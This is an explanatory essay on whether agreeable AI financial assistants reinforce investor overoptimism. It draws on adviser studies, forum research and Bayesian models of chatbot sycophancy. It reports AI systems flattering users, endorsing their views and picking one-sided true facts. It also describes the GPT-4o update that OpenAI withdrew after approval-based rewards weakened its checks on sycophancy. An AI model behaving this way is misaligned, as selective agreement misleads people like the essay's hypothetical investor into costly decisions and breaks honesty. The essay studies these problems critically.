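# AI financial assistants and investor overoptimism: does agreeable advice reinforce it?

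## Optimistic investors, agreeable chatbots and what reinforcement means

AI financial assistants are programs that answer questions about money in ordinary conversation. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to behave as a helpful assistant. People use them to plan budgets, compare funds and, increasingly, judge whether an investment idea is any good. That last use raises a concern because chatbots have a well-documented tendency, usually called sycophancy, to agree with the view a user has stated or implied, at the expense of accuracy. An investor who is already too optimistic might become more so after such a conversation, and invest on that basis. Studies so far disagree on whether this happens and how often.

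Dana, a hypothetical investor, is 34 and has $50,000 in savings and no other reserve. She is sure that a chip maker's stock will double within a year and wants to put $30,000 into it. She asks an AI assistant to check her reasoning.

### Overoptimism, overconfidence and their price

Overoptimism means expecting a higher return, or a lower risk, than the evidence supports. A rough calculation shows how overoptimistic Dana may be. Suppose the stock has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) of 50%, which is high but not unusual for a single technology company. In the textbook model, where the logarithm of the price follows a normal distribution, the stock has about a 7% chance of doubling within a year. With a volatility of 70%, the chance is still only about 11%. Dana may have information that the model leaves out, but she would need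 a great deal of it to be sure the stock will double.

Overconfidence means being surer of one's own judgement or skill than one's record justifies, whereas overoptimism is about the investment. The two often occur together, but someone can be pessimistic about the whole market and still overconfident in their ability to predict when it will fall.

The best-known estimates of what overconfidence costs investors come from two American economists, Barber and Odean. Their 2000 paper, *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, used a large discount broker's account records to follow 66,465 households from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household 16.4%, and the households that traded most 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow over six years to about $26,900 in the market and about $19,100 for the most active traders. Barber and Odean put the average household's return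 before trading costs at 18.7%, slightly above the market's, so poor stock picking was not the main problem. The average household replaced three quarters of its portfolio every year, and commissions and spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) reduced its return to 16.4%.

Account records show trades but not states of mind, so the economists offered overconfidence as an explanation in that study without measuring it. In their next paper, *Boys will be Boys*, Barber and Odean (2001) tried to test that explanation more directly. Psychologists had found men more overconfident than women in areas such as finance, so if overconfidence drives trading, men should trade more and lower their returns more by doing so. Across more than 35,000 households, men traded 45% more than women, and trading cut men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year, compared with 1.72 for women. This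 fits the prediction, but gender is a crude proxy for overconfidence, and men and women may differ in other ways that affect how often they trade. Commissions have also fallen a long way since the 1990s, so the same habits would probably cost less now.

Neither study gives a good estimate of what Dana's plan could cost her, because she intends to trade once and the transaction costs would be trivial. Her danger is concentration, because $30,000 is 60% of everything she has. If the stock halves, she loses $15,000 with nothing to offset it. That would be a reckless stake even with a much better forecast. An assistant that checks her reasoning therefore has to check both the forecast and the size of the bet, since a reply can be frank about the first and still leave the second unchallenged.

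### How training on approval produces agreement

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a conversational assistant, contributes a lot to sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process. Staff first fine-tune the text predictor on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight given to each shapes the resulting model.

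In a made-up example, a candid reply to Dana scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while an agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight and approval the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.66. If accuracy carries 40%, the agreeable reply scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.64. The agreeable reply comes out ahead whenever the weight on accuracy is below about 56%. This can happen without anyone intending flattery, because it is enough that people, on average, rate answers that side with them somewhat higher.

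AI assistants do seem to agree with users too readily. The standard reference is a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. They concluded that sycophancy is a general behaviour of AI assistants, probably driven in part by human preference judgements. O'Brien (2026) quotes this finding in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* while describing newer work.

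On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In a statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the clicks. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. Users who tried the update liked it, but user approval is a poor test for sycophancy because sycophancy makes a model likeable. A few expert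 testers felt that something was off, and the company launched the update anyway.

The tendency persisted after that update. O'Brien describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, those who had discussed a personal conflict with an over-affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right. Making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content made no difference, so the effect came from what the chatbot endorsed, not its warmth. However, the experiments involved personal conflicts, which rarely have a checkable answer.

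Financial advice may be different. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, explains why a model trained on approval might be expected to soften its warning when an investor is already keen on a scheme: the investor's wording signals which answer will please. Questions worded this way, such as Dana's, have a motivated framing. The prediction failed when Powdthavee tested it on fraudulent schemes. Training on approval is a good reason to look for sycophancy in financial replies, but it does not guarantee sycophancy, because other parts of training, such as those that reward accuracy and caution, work against it.

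### The assistants, and who uses them

"Assistant" covers products that differ in what they know about the user and in their legal position. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, answers questions on any subject and is not set up as a financial service. A platform assistant is a chatbot that a broker, bank or wealth platform runs for its customers, often with access to their holdings. A robo-adviser, an older kind of product, is a regulated automated service that turns a customer's answers to a questionnaire into a portfolio, and it need not converse at all. Dana would struggle to get a 60% position in one chip maker from a robo-adviser, since a standard questionnaire has nowhere to enter her theory about chips, whereas her conversation with a chatbot is entirely about that theory.

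General-purpose chatbots became somewhat more like the platforms during 2026. In May, OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that American subscribers to the Pro plan could link their accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions. The cheaper Plus plan followed in June. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and debts, but cannot change anything in the accounts. OpenAI tells users that the feature does not replace professional advice. It also said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics.

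Anthropic began a similar American beta for paying subscribers on 5 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026), Claude can read up to 24 months of transactions and an investment account's balance, but not its holdings or trades, and Anthropic does not intend the feature to provide investment advice. Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026) notes that Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet.

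The link could matter a good deal for Dana. An unlinked chatbot has only what she types, and she may not think to mention that she has no other reserve. A linked one could see the $50,000, but it is unclear whether it would bring up the figure when she is excited about a plan. The published scores do not help much. OpenAI reported that the feature's default model scored 79 out of 100 on a benchmark OpenAI developed with finance professionals. That score combines answer quality and accuracy, with no separate figure for how the model treats a user whose premise is wrong. The feature also stores goals and plans as "financial memories". In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. An obvious test is whether an assistant becomes more sycophantic when it has a stored memory of Dana's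 enthusiasm from last month.

Estimates of how many investors use AI vary widely depending on who is asked and what they are asked about. The most careful estimate, which is also among the lowest, comes from a Gallup poll that Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Among American adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year, 18% had used AI tools, 32% had used a professional adviser and 73% had done their own internet research. Three quarters of adults had sought some guidance, so roughly one adult in seven had used AI for it. Gallup surveyed 5,075 people in March and April 2026, using a sample designed to represent the country (The Commercial Record, 2026). About three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise for managing money, but only 3% had a great deal (Morga, 2026).

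SoFi, which sells financial services, reports in its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) that 75% of investors use AI for decisions. This conflicts less with Gallup's figure than it seems to, because SoFi counted investors while Gallup counted everyone who had sought any financial guidance, and "using AI for decisions" can cover anything from looking up a term to picking a stock. Surveys that asked narrower questions found lower shares. In October 2025, eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) found that 19% of 11,000 private investors in 13 countries used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year earlier. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* covers a Fidelity International survey that put the British share at 23%, ranging from 36% of investors aged 18 to 34 to 5% of those over 55.

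Dana is at the young end of that slope. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing, and that many respondents wrongly believed regulation covers what it tells them. The sample was small. Panayi's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* puts it at 666 adults and reports that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. YouGov found that 10% of Americans who invest without an adviser give AI as one of their reasons for not using one.

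### From a belief to a loss

Agreement costs Dana money only if several things happen in order. She starts with a belief that the evidence does not support, and the assistant endorses it. Her confidence then rises, or a doubt that would have stopped her fades. She buys the stock, or buys more of it than she would have, and it does worse than whatever she would otherwise have held. Any of these steps can fail to happen. If she was going to make the same purchase anyway, the reply made no difference, however fawning it was. Even if each of the four steps after the initial belief followed half the time, only one overoptimistic user in sixteen would lose money through the assistant's agreement.

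Most research covers only one or two links in the chain from a chatbot's reply to an investor's losses, and a result about one link does not carry over to the next. Grading replies does not show whether readers believe them, and people who report more confidence may not trade differently. Surveys of losses measure the outcome but not the steps that led to it. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the services platform Pearl.com, cited in PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026), 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The figure does not show whether the chatbot had agreed with something the person already believed, or what the same people would have lost without it.

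Reinforcement here means a rise in a user's confidence in a belief, caused by the conversation, beyond what the evidence in the conversation supports. Suppose Dana starts out thinking a stock has an 80% chance of doubling. If the chatbot's reply contains no new facts and she ends at 90%, all ten points are reinforcement. If the reply includes news of a large order that would justify moving to 83%, and she still ends at 90%, the reinforcement is seven points. If the reply gives her good reasons to drop to 40% and she drops only to 70%, she is still badly overoptimistic, but the conversation has corrected her too little rather than reinforced her belief.

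An encouraging reply can also have different causes. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that demand for chips is strong and that the company is well placed. The evidence may support this, in which case the agreement is simply a correct answer. Or the model may say it because Dana does, and would have called the company overpriced if she had been sceptical; only this is sycophancy. The model may also have a bullish default, a tendency to predict that prices will rise whatever the user thinks. Researchers have measured this tendency in chatbots' replies to posts on a stock forum.

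One reply cannot separate these, but several can. A tester puts the same facts to the model twice, once in the words of an enthusiast and once with no view attached, and compares both forecasts with what the evidence supports:

(forecast for the enthusiast − evidence) = (forecast for the enthusiast − neutral forecast) + (neutral forecast − evidence)

If the model forecasts a 40% return to the enthusiast and 15% to the neutral user, and the evidence supports 8%, the enthusiast's forecast is 32 points too high. Sycophancy accounts for 25 of those points and the model's bullish default for the other 7. Both users must present the same facts, because better arguments from the enthusiast would justify a higher forecast. Training the model to stop deferring to users would remove the 25 points but leave the 7. Training it to disagree with everyone would also remove warranted agreement.

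The 8% is the weak point in this arithmetic. A tester can measure the first difference without knowing anything about the stock, by changing the wording and reading the replies. To measure the second, the tester has to judge what forecast would have been reasonable, and one stock's return over one year is almost no evidence of that. Even if Dana's chip maker doubled, her certainty would still have been unjustified.

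## Human advisers and investor forums: what they do to optimistic beliefs

An agreeable chatbot leaves Dana worse off only if she would otherwise have received better advice or none. Judging by Gallup's poll, her most likely alternatives are her own online research and a professional adviser. She could also ask a friend, but in Powdthavee's study, lay people acting as advisers missed fraud more often than language models did.

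### What advisers tell a client with a bad portfolio

The most direct evidence on professional advisers comes from an audit study, in which researchers send people posing as customers to see how a business treats them. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained auditors to meet financial advisers and present different portfolios, one of which reflected returns-chasing, the habit of buying whatever has risen lately, hoping it will keep rising. Many advisers charge clients no direct fee and live on commissions from the funds they sell, so they earn more when clients keep moving into last year's winners.

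Other portfolios offered advisers little income. One held company stock, which pays a fund seller nothing until the client sells it. Another held index funds, which copy a market index for a very low fee and leave little room for a commission.

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers encouraged clients to chase returns, which is a mistake. The advisers also pushed actively managed funds, where a manager picks the investments and charges more for it, even on clients who already had a sound, well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. This is not sycophancy, since an adviser who simply agreed with everyone would have left those portfolios alone. The researchers concluded that advisers fail to correct their clients' biases and often reinforce the ones that make the advisers money.

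The researchers chose the portfolios, so the portfolio probably caused the adviser's response. The explanation from pay is a natural inference, but an adviser who sincerely believed that good managers beat the market would also talk a client out of index funds. Because the auditors were acting and had no beliefs to strengthen, the study measures advisers' encouragement but not whether it makes real clients more confident.

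An adviser on commission would have a reason to disagree with Dana, because $30,000 in a chip maker's stock earns the adviser no commission from selling funds. The adviser might give her a sound warning about concentration, then recommend a technology fund with excellent recent returns and a high fee.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes with their own money

One way to tell self-interest from honest error is to look at what advisers buy for themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses records from two large Canadian firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The records include most of the advisers' personal accounts.

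Advisers who knowingly sold poor products would presumably have avoided those products themselves. Estate agents behave somewhat like this. Levitt and Syverson found that agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices (cited in a manuscript version of the Canadian study, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018).

The Canadian advisers invested their own money much as their clients did. Their funds charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds, and they held 1.2% of their money in passive funds, compared with 1.5% for clients. They traded more than their clients and chased returns slightly more. The average fund bought by an adviser had ranked in the 63rd percentile for its previous year's return, compared with the 60th for clients. Funds picked at random would average near the 50th.

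Advisers and their clients both trailed passive benchmarks by about 3% a year, after adjusting for risk. Linnainmaa and colleagues could not distinguish either group's performance before fees from the benchmark's, so the main problem was cost, much as Barber and Odean had found among American households. If a benchmark fund returned 7% a year, Dana's $50,000 would grow to about $98,000 in ten years; with a return 3 percentage points lower, it would reach about $74,000.

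Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers held expensive funds just so they could tell clients "I own this myself". Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them. Advisers with large personal portfolios, who would have lost the most money by pretending, invested even more like their clients. The strongest reason is that advisers who left the industry kept chasing returns and buying expensive funds, even though they no longer had clients to persuade.

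It is also possible that clients pick advisers who already think as they do, in which case the adviser changes nothing. To test this, the researchers followed clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the business. The firm usually passed the whole client list to one successor. Among displaced clients who stayed with the firm, 87% went to the same new adviser as the rest of their group. These clients' own stable habits explained about 31% of the variation in the fees they paid, and adding the adviser's identity raised that to about 48%. This is the study's best causal evidence that advisers affect what their clients buy, because the clients mostly did not choose the new adviser.

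There is weaker evidence that the advisers' beliefs are responsible. The correlations between an adviser's own trading habits and those common among the adviser's clients were consistent but modest, ranging from 0.12 to 0.31. Linnainmaa and colleagues accept that conflicts of interest may be decisive for some advisers, and that results may differ at other firms and in other countries. Financial institutions also supplied the data and C$55,000 in research support, and a finding of honest error suits the industry better than a finding of self-dealing. Still, it is hard to see how the funding could explain why advisers lost their own money in the same way as their clients.

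The two studies can be reconciled, because an adviser can profit from a belief while holding it sincerely. The audit recorded what advisers recommended, while the Canadian records show what advisers bought for themselves. Commissions may help sincere advisers prosper, since someone who believes in expensive funds probably sells more of them than someone who has to pretend.

This matters for regulation because a duty of loyalty does not correct an adviser's honest mistakes. The duty requires advisers to put the client's interest ahead of their own, so it bars them from recommending something other than what they think is best for the client. Suppose an adviser thinks an index fund would suit Dana best but sells her a fund charging 2.4% to earn the commission. The duty forbids that, and enforcing it would save her most of the fee. But if the adviser believes the 2.4% fund is better, and holds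 it in their own pension, recommending it does not breach the duty, and Dana still pays the 2.4%.

The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would add one percentage point a year to the returns on retirement accounts. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller gain, because advisers with mistaken beliefs already treat their clients as they treat themselves. Their study did not test this directly, because Canadian law did not hold these advisers to a fiduciary duty, a strict duty of loyalty to clients. By the same reasoning, removing every commercial motive from the company that runs a chatbot with a bullish default would not by itself change the chatbot's forecast.

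Even a mistaken adviser might help Dana. The Canadian advisers were licensed to sell mutual funds but not individual stocks. Their clients' portfolios could have been more diversified, but their volatility unrelated to the world market was only about 7% a year. For a single chip stock with a volatility of 50%, that figure is several times as high. The adviser might cost her $1,500 a year on $50,000, which is a worse deal than an index fund but probably a better one than putting 60% of her savings into one company.

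### Bulls who follow bulls

On a forum, Dana would choose whose advice to read. StockTwits is a social network where investors post short messages about particular stocks and can tag each message as bullish (expecting the price to rise) or bearish (expecting it to fall). Users see later posts from the people they follow in a newsfeed. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023), in *Echo Chambers*, used these tags and follows to check whether 400,000 users sought out people who agreed with them.

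Self-described bulls were five times more likely than self-described bears to follow someone bullish about the same stock. Over the next 50 days, a bull's feed contained 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear's. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2021), a draft that describes the tests in more detail, also counts each poster once a day so that a few people who post constantly don't dominate. On that count, about 95% of what a bull saw was bullish, against 65% for a bear. Roughly 80% of tagged messages on the site are bullish, so even the bears were reading mostly optimists.

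Bulls and bears might differ for reasons other than seeking agreement. Good news about a company, for example, could produce both more bulls and more bullish people to follow. Cookson and colleagues therefore compared bulls and bears on the same stock on the same day, and the pattern held. When they compared the same user's behaviour towards the same stock before and after the user's view changed, the effect was roughly half as large. So part of the pattern comes from the kind of person who tends to be bullish, and part changes with the person's current opinion.

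Users who announced that they had traded were two to three times more likely than users who only stated an opinion to follow people who shared their view, even though ignoring bad news about a stock they own can cost them money. The tendency was also nearly twice as strong around earnings announcements, when new public information should bring opinions closer together. Professionals showed it too, though less than other users.

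Bearish StockTwits users sought out other bears, so the pleasure of optimism can't be the whole explanation. Bulls and bears were both looking for confirmation, which is a slightly different problem from a forum full of enthusiasts. Dana can do the same with a chatbot by asking for "the case for" her stock. If the chatbot is also sycophantic, it will agree with her without being asked, so she won't have to look for an agreeable source as a StockTwits user does.

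The link between users' declared views and later returns is weaker evidence than the link between those views and whom they follow. Abnormal returns, the part of a stock's returns that general market movements do not explain, were 1.9% lower over the five trading days after users declared themselves bullish, and correspondingly higher after bearish declarations. The shortfall was 2.3% for users whose feed over the previous month had contained only one kind of opinion, and about one percentage point smaller for those with an even mix. On Dana's $30,000, that difference would be about $300 over the week.

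The echo chamber may not have caused the $300 difference, because Cookson and colleagues report only an association and nobody assigned the feeds at random. The most excited users may both surround themselves with agreement and buy stocks after a sharp rise, in which case they would have done badly with any feed. The returns are also measured from the moment a user declares a view, and many people who declare a view never trade on it.

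### AI-written posts on two forums

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots have written some of what investors read on forums, which makes forum replies harder to use as a human baseline for comparison with chatbots. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, studied AI-written content on two sites up to the end of 2024. Seeking Alpha publishes investment articles. Its more than 60 editors review every submission, and the site pays authors and requires them to disclose their holdings in the companies they cover. r/WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum known for memes and high-risk bets. Posts appear instantly, users can be anonymous, and the reward is upvotes and standing in the community.

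Hirshleifer and colleagues identified AI-written material with GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that AI wrote all or part of a text. GPTZero measures how predictable the wording is and how much that predictability varies through the text, since people tend to write less evenly than language models. It also classifies individual sentences with a neural network and checks passages against existing writing, so that it doesn't flag a famous quotation as AI-written just because the wording is predictable. When the researchers tested it on posts from before ChatGPT and on AI imitations of both sites' styles, it classified 98% correctly.

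The detector is accurate, but AI posts are rare enough for small error rates to matter. Suppose AI wrote 3% of posts, and the detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. About a quarter of the flagged posts would then be human. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one, unless the wrongly flagged authors differ from other human authors in some relevant way. The researchers also excluded WallStreetBets messages of 50 words or fewer, which are hard to classify and make up most of the forum, so their main results there describe only its longer posts.

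By this measure, the AI share on Seeking Alpha peaked at 13.7% in late 2023, then fell to about 3% after the site banned AI-generated articles. On WallStreetBets, the share rose to about 7% by December 2024.

| | Seeking Alpha | r/WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| When AI use is higher | When an author covers a company for the first time in six months (22% higher) | After heavy buying of the stock by private investors (44–55% higher) |
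| Disagreement among commenters | About 10% lower after AI articles | No clear difference |
| How closely comments follow the post's mood | No clear difference | At least twice as closely for AI posts |
| Whether the mood of AI posts predicts the next week's return | Yes, better than that of human articles | No |
| Trading over the next five days | Gap between buying and selling prices about 5% narrower | Higher volume and more volatile prices |
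| Odds of an extreme one-day gain within five days | 28.5% lower, on weak evidence | 44% higher |

Economists distinguish informed trading, which responds to something relevant to a company's value, from noise trading, which responds to anything else, such as a mood or a meme. Hirshleifer and colleagues read the Seeking Alpha results as a sign of more information. Writers there seem to use AI to save research effort on unfamiliar companies, and an editor checks the result. On WallStreetBets, people turn to AI once a stock is popular. Their readers adopt the mood and trading increases, but the posts have no measurable power to predict returns, so this looks like noise trading. It is also the closer parallel to Dana's situation, because people there are already enthusiastic when they turn to AI.

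All of these results are correlations. Heavy buying precedes AI use on WallStreetBets and could make prices volatile whether people or AI write the posts. The researchers adjusted for news, recent returns and recent volatility. They also found no link between human posts and extreme gains on the same forum, which is some evidence against the idea that any burst of posting would show the same pattern, but other causes remain possible. Comparing two sites also cannot show that editing makes the difference, because the sites differ in their readers' wealth and experience, how they reward authors and which companies they cover.

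Some of the findings are also less settled because they changed between drafts. In the July 2025 draft of *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that AI content did not predict future returns on either site and that disagreement fell on both. In the December version, with Hirshleifer as an additional author, they reported that AI articles on Seeking Alpha did predict returns and that disagreement fell only there. The Seeking Alpha patterns in AI use and readers' disagreement appeared mainly before the ban, though there were few AI articles after it to test. The rise in volume, volatility and extreme gains after AI posts on WallStreetBets appears in both versions, so that pattern deserves more confidence, though this doesn't show that AI caused it.

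Hirshleifer and colleagues had the finished posts but not the prompts that produced them, so they could not tell whether a chatbot wrote a bullish post because it was instructed to or because it was sycophantic. An author who is keen on a stock and asks a chatbot for a bullish post will usually get one. The same text could also come from asking whether the stock is any good and receiving an agreeable answer, in which case an author who pastes it into the forum passes the chatbot's sycophancy on to everyone who reads it.

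## How one-sided agreement raises a reasonable investor's confidence

An assistant can make Dana too confident without telling her anything false if it chooses facts that suit her view and she takes them for a fair sample. Two formal models from early 2026 show that this can happen even to users who reason perfectly.

### What five favourable facts are worth

Suppose Dana is more cautious than before, and gives her chip stock a 60% chance of beating the market over the next year. She asks the assistant about the company and gets five facts, all true and encouraging but none decisive. A fact picked at random about the company would be encouraging with probability 0.6 if the stock is going to beat the market, and 0.4 if it isn't.

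Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, tells her to multiply her odds by how much likelier the fact is if she is right than if she is wrong. For a favourable fact that is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A 60% chance is odds of 1.5 to 1, so after five favourable facts:

1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4 to 1, or about 92%

This is correct if the assistant picked its facts at random. But suppose it searched for good news because she sounded keen, and would have found five favourable facts even about a stock that was going to lag. Then the list was equally likely whether or not the stock was going to lag, so each fact multiplies the odds by 1, her confidence should still be 60%, and the whole 32-point rise is reinforcement.

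There are many cases in between:

| How the assistant chose each fact | A favourable fact multiplies the odds by | Dana's chance after five |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 | 92% |
| The better of two true facts | 1.31 | 85% |
| At random half the time, otherwise good news whether true or not | 1.14 | 75% |
| The best of ten true facts | 1.01 | 61% |
| Good news in any case | 1 | 60% |

An assistant with more facts to choose from can nearly always find a favorable one, so finding one is weaker evidence that the stock is a good investment. There are far more than ten facts online about any large chip maker.

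### Replies that assume the user is right

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. Their user has some initial evidence and gives each hypothesis a probability. She picks one hypothesis to tell the chatbot, with a chance equal to her belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would reply with data from the real world, and over many replies she would approach the truth. The sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of data she would expect to see if the hypothesis she voiced were true. She takes this for independent evidence and updates in the usual way:

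new belief in a hypothesis ∝ (probability of the reply if it is true) × (old belief in it)

Her only mistake is about where the reply came from.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such conversations leave the average belief unchanged. Suppose 100 investors each think a stock has a 60% chance of beating the market. Sixty tell the chatbot that the stock will beat the market, and 40 say it won't. The chatbot gives each investor a fact drawn as if that investor were right, so about 52 receive a favourable fact and rise to 69%, while 48 receive an unfavourable one and fall to 50%. The average is still 60%. If the conversations continue long enough, about 60 investors will become certain that the stock will beat the market and about 40 that it won't, regardless of how it then performs.

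By itself, this mechanism makes pessimists more confident in their views as much as optimists. It makes investors as a group more optimistic only if optimists ask more of the questions or the chatbot is also bullish by default. The first condition is plausible, given that about 80% of tagged messages on StockTwits are bullish. A study that compared only average forecasts before and after a conversation could miss the effect entirely.

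Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle the psychologist Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example suggests narrower guesses, such as "numbers rising by two". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence out of 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

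When the chatbot had no special instructions on choosing sequences, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points. The results were similar when the chatbot was told to fit its sequences to the participant's guess (8.4% and 9.5 points). Among people who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. The sequences chosen to fit a participant's guess also fit the true rule, so they misled people only through what they left out.

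This is good evidence that one-sided examples do harm, but it doesn't establish why ordinary GPT-5.1 supplied them. One possible explanation Batista and Griffiths list is that a model may treat a guess as a request for an illustration, which has little to do with training on approval. They also found the ordinary chatbot statistically equivalent to the guess-fitting one, but their test allowed a wide gap in discovery rates, up to 11.9 percentage points. More people dropped out of the random-number group before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the guess-fitting group), but too few to explain a confidence gap of over 60 points.

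An experiment by Rathje and colleagues also suggests that the choice of facts matters more than the flattery. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, one-sided facts were the main reason people became more extreme and more certain. Validation mainly made them enjoy the conversation more.

### When only some replies are sycophantic

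Real assistants sometimes disagree, and much of what they report is true. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate conversations in which the degree of sycophancy can vary. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. At 60%, she says that the stock will win six times in ten.
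2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, with the same 0.6 and 0.4 probabilities as in Dana's case.
3. With a probability called π, it replies with whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of its two facts at random.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the reply were an honest draw, and starts the next round with her new belief.

If a few misleading replies move the investor toward a mistaken view, she voices it more often, and the chatbot then supports it more often. This happens even though the chatbot isn't steering her toward any particular view.

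Chandra and colleagues started users at 50% confidence and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. They counted the users who at any point became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis. Very few did with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even when π was only 0.1, and it reached one half when every reply was sycophantic, because nothing the user heard depended on the truth. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every level of π above zero, so agreement added to the harm done by false claims.

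Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered the rate but did not remove the effect. Suppose Dana's stock is going to lag, so only 40% of the facts favour it, but she keeps saying she is bullish. An assistant that draws two facts and reports the more favourable one gives her bad news only when both are bad, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). She hears good news the other 64% of the time, even though most of the facts are bad. If the assistant picks facts this way in only some of its replies and at random in the rest, good news outnumbers bad on average once the share of sycophantic replies passes about 42%. Below that share, she hears more bad news than good on average, and only an unlucky run of favourable facts would mislead her.

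It is hard to tell which side of that line real assistants are on. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough value for π, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths cite a 58% sycophancy rate from the same tests, but add that models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The tests used medical and mathematical questions, and neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks agreeable facts about a company.

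The simulated user also learns only from the chatbot, and each fact is weak evidence. A real reply may contain much more information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that the information in AI advice generally outweighs its sycophancy.

### Users who know about it

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not π, how often it does so. She initially treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the stock together. False certainty was much rarer for this user, but still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agreed so regularly that she noticed and discounted it. A chatbot restricted to true facts misled her more often than one that could invent them, probably because selective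 truths are harder to detect. For a wary investor, an accurate and moderately agreeable assistant may therefore be riskier than one that flatters blatantly.

An investor also has to discount the replies by the right amount. If Dana assumes that half the replies are honest when none are, she ends at 75%, which is better than 92% but still 15 points too high.

People often fail to discount filtered evidence at all, even when they know how it was filtered. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) ran an experiment in Bonn in which a computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150 and participants estimated their average. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants could start only after correctly answering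 questions about this procedure.

In one round, participants saw 150, and those who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers therefore had to be below 100, or about 70 each on average. Including them gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers. Across the experiment, many participants appeared to ignore the hidden numbers completely. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but an on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they could not see roughly halved the error. This suggests that many people had more trouble remembering the missing evidence than adjusting for it.

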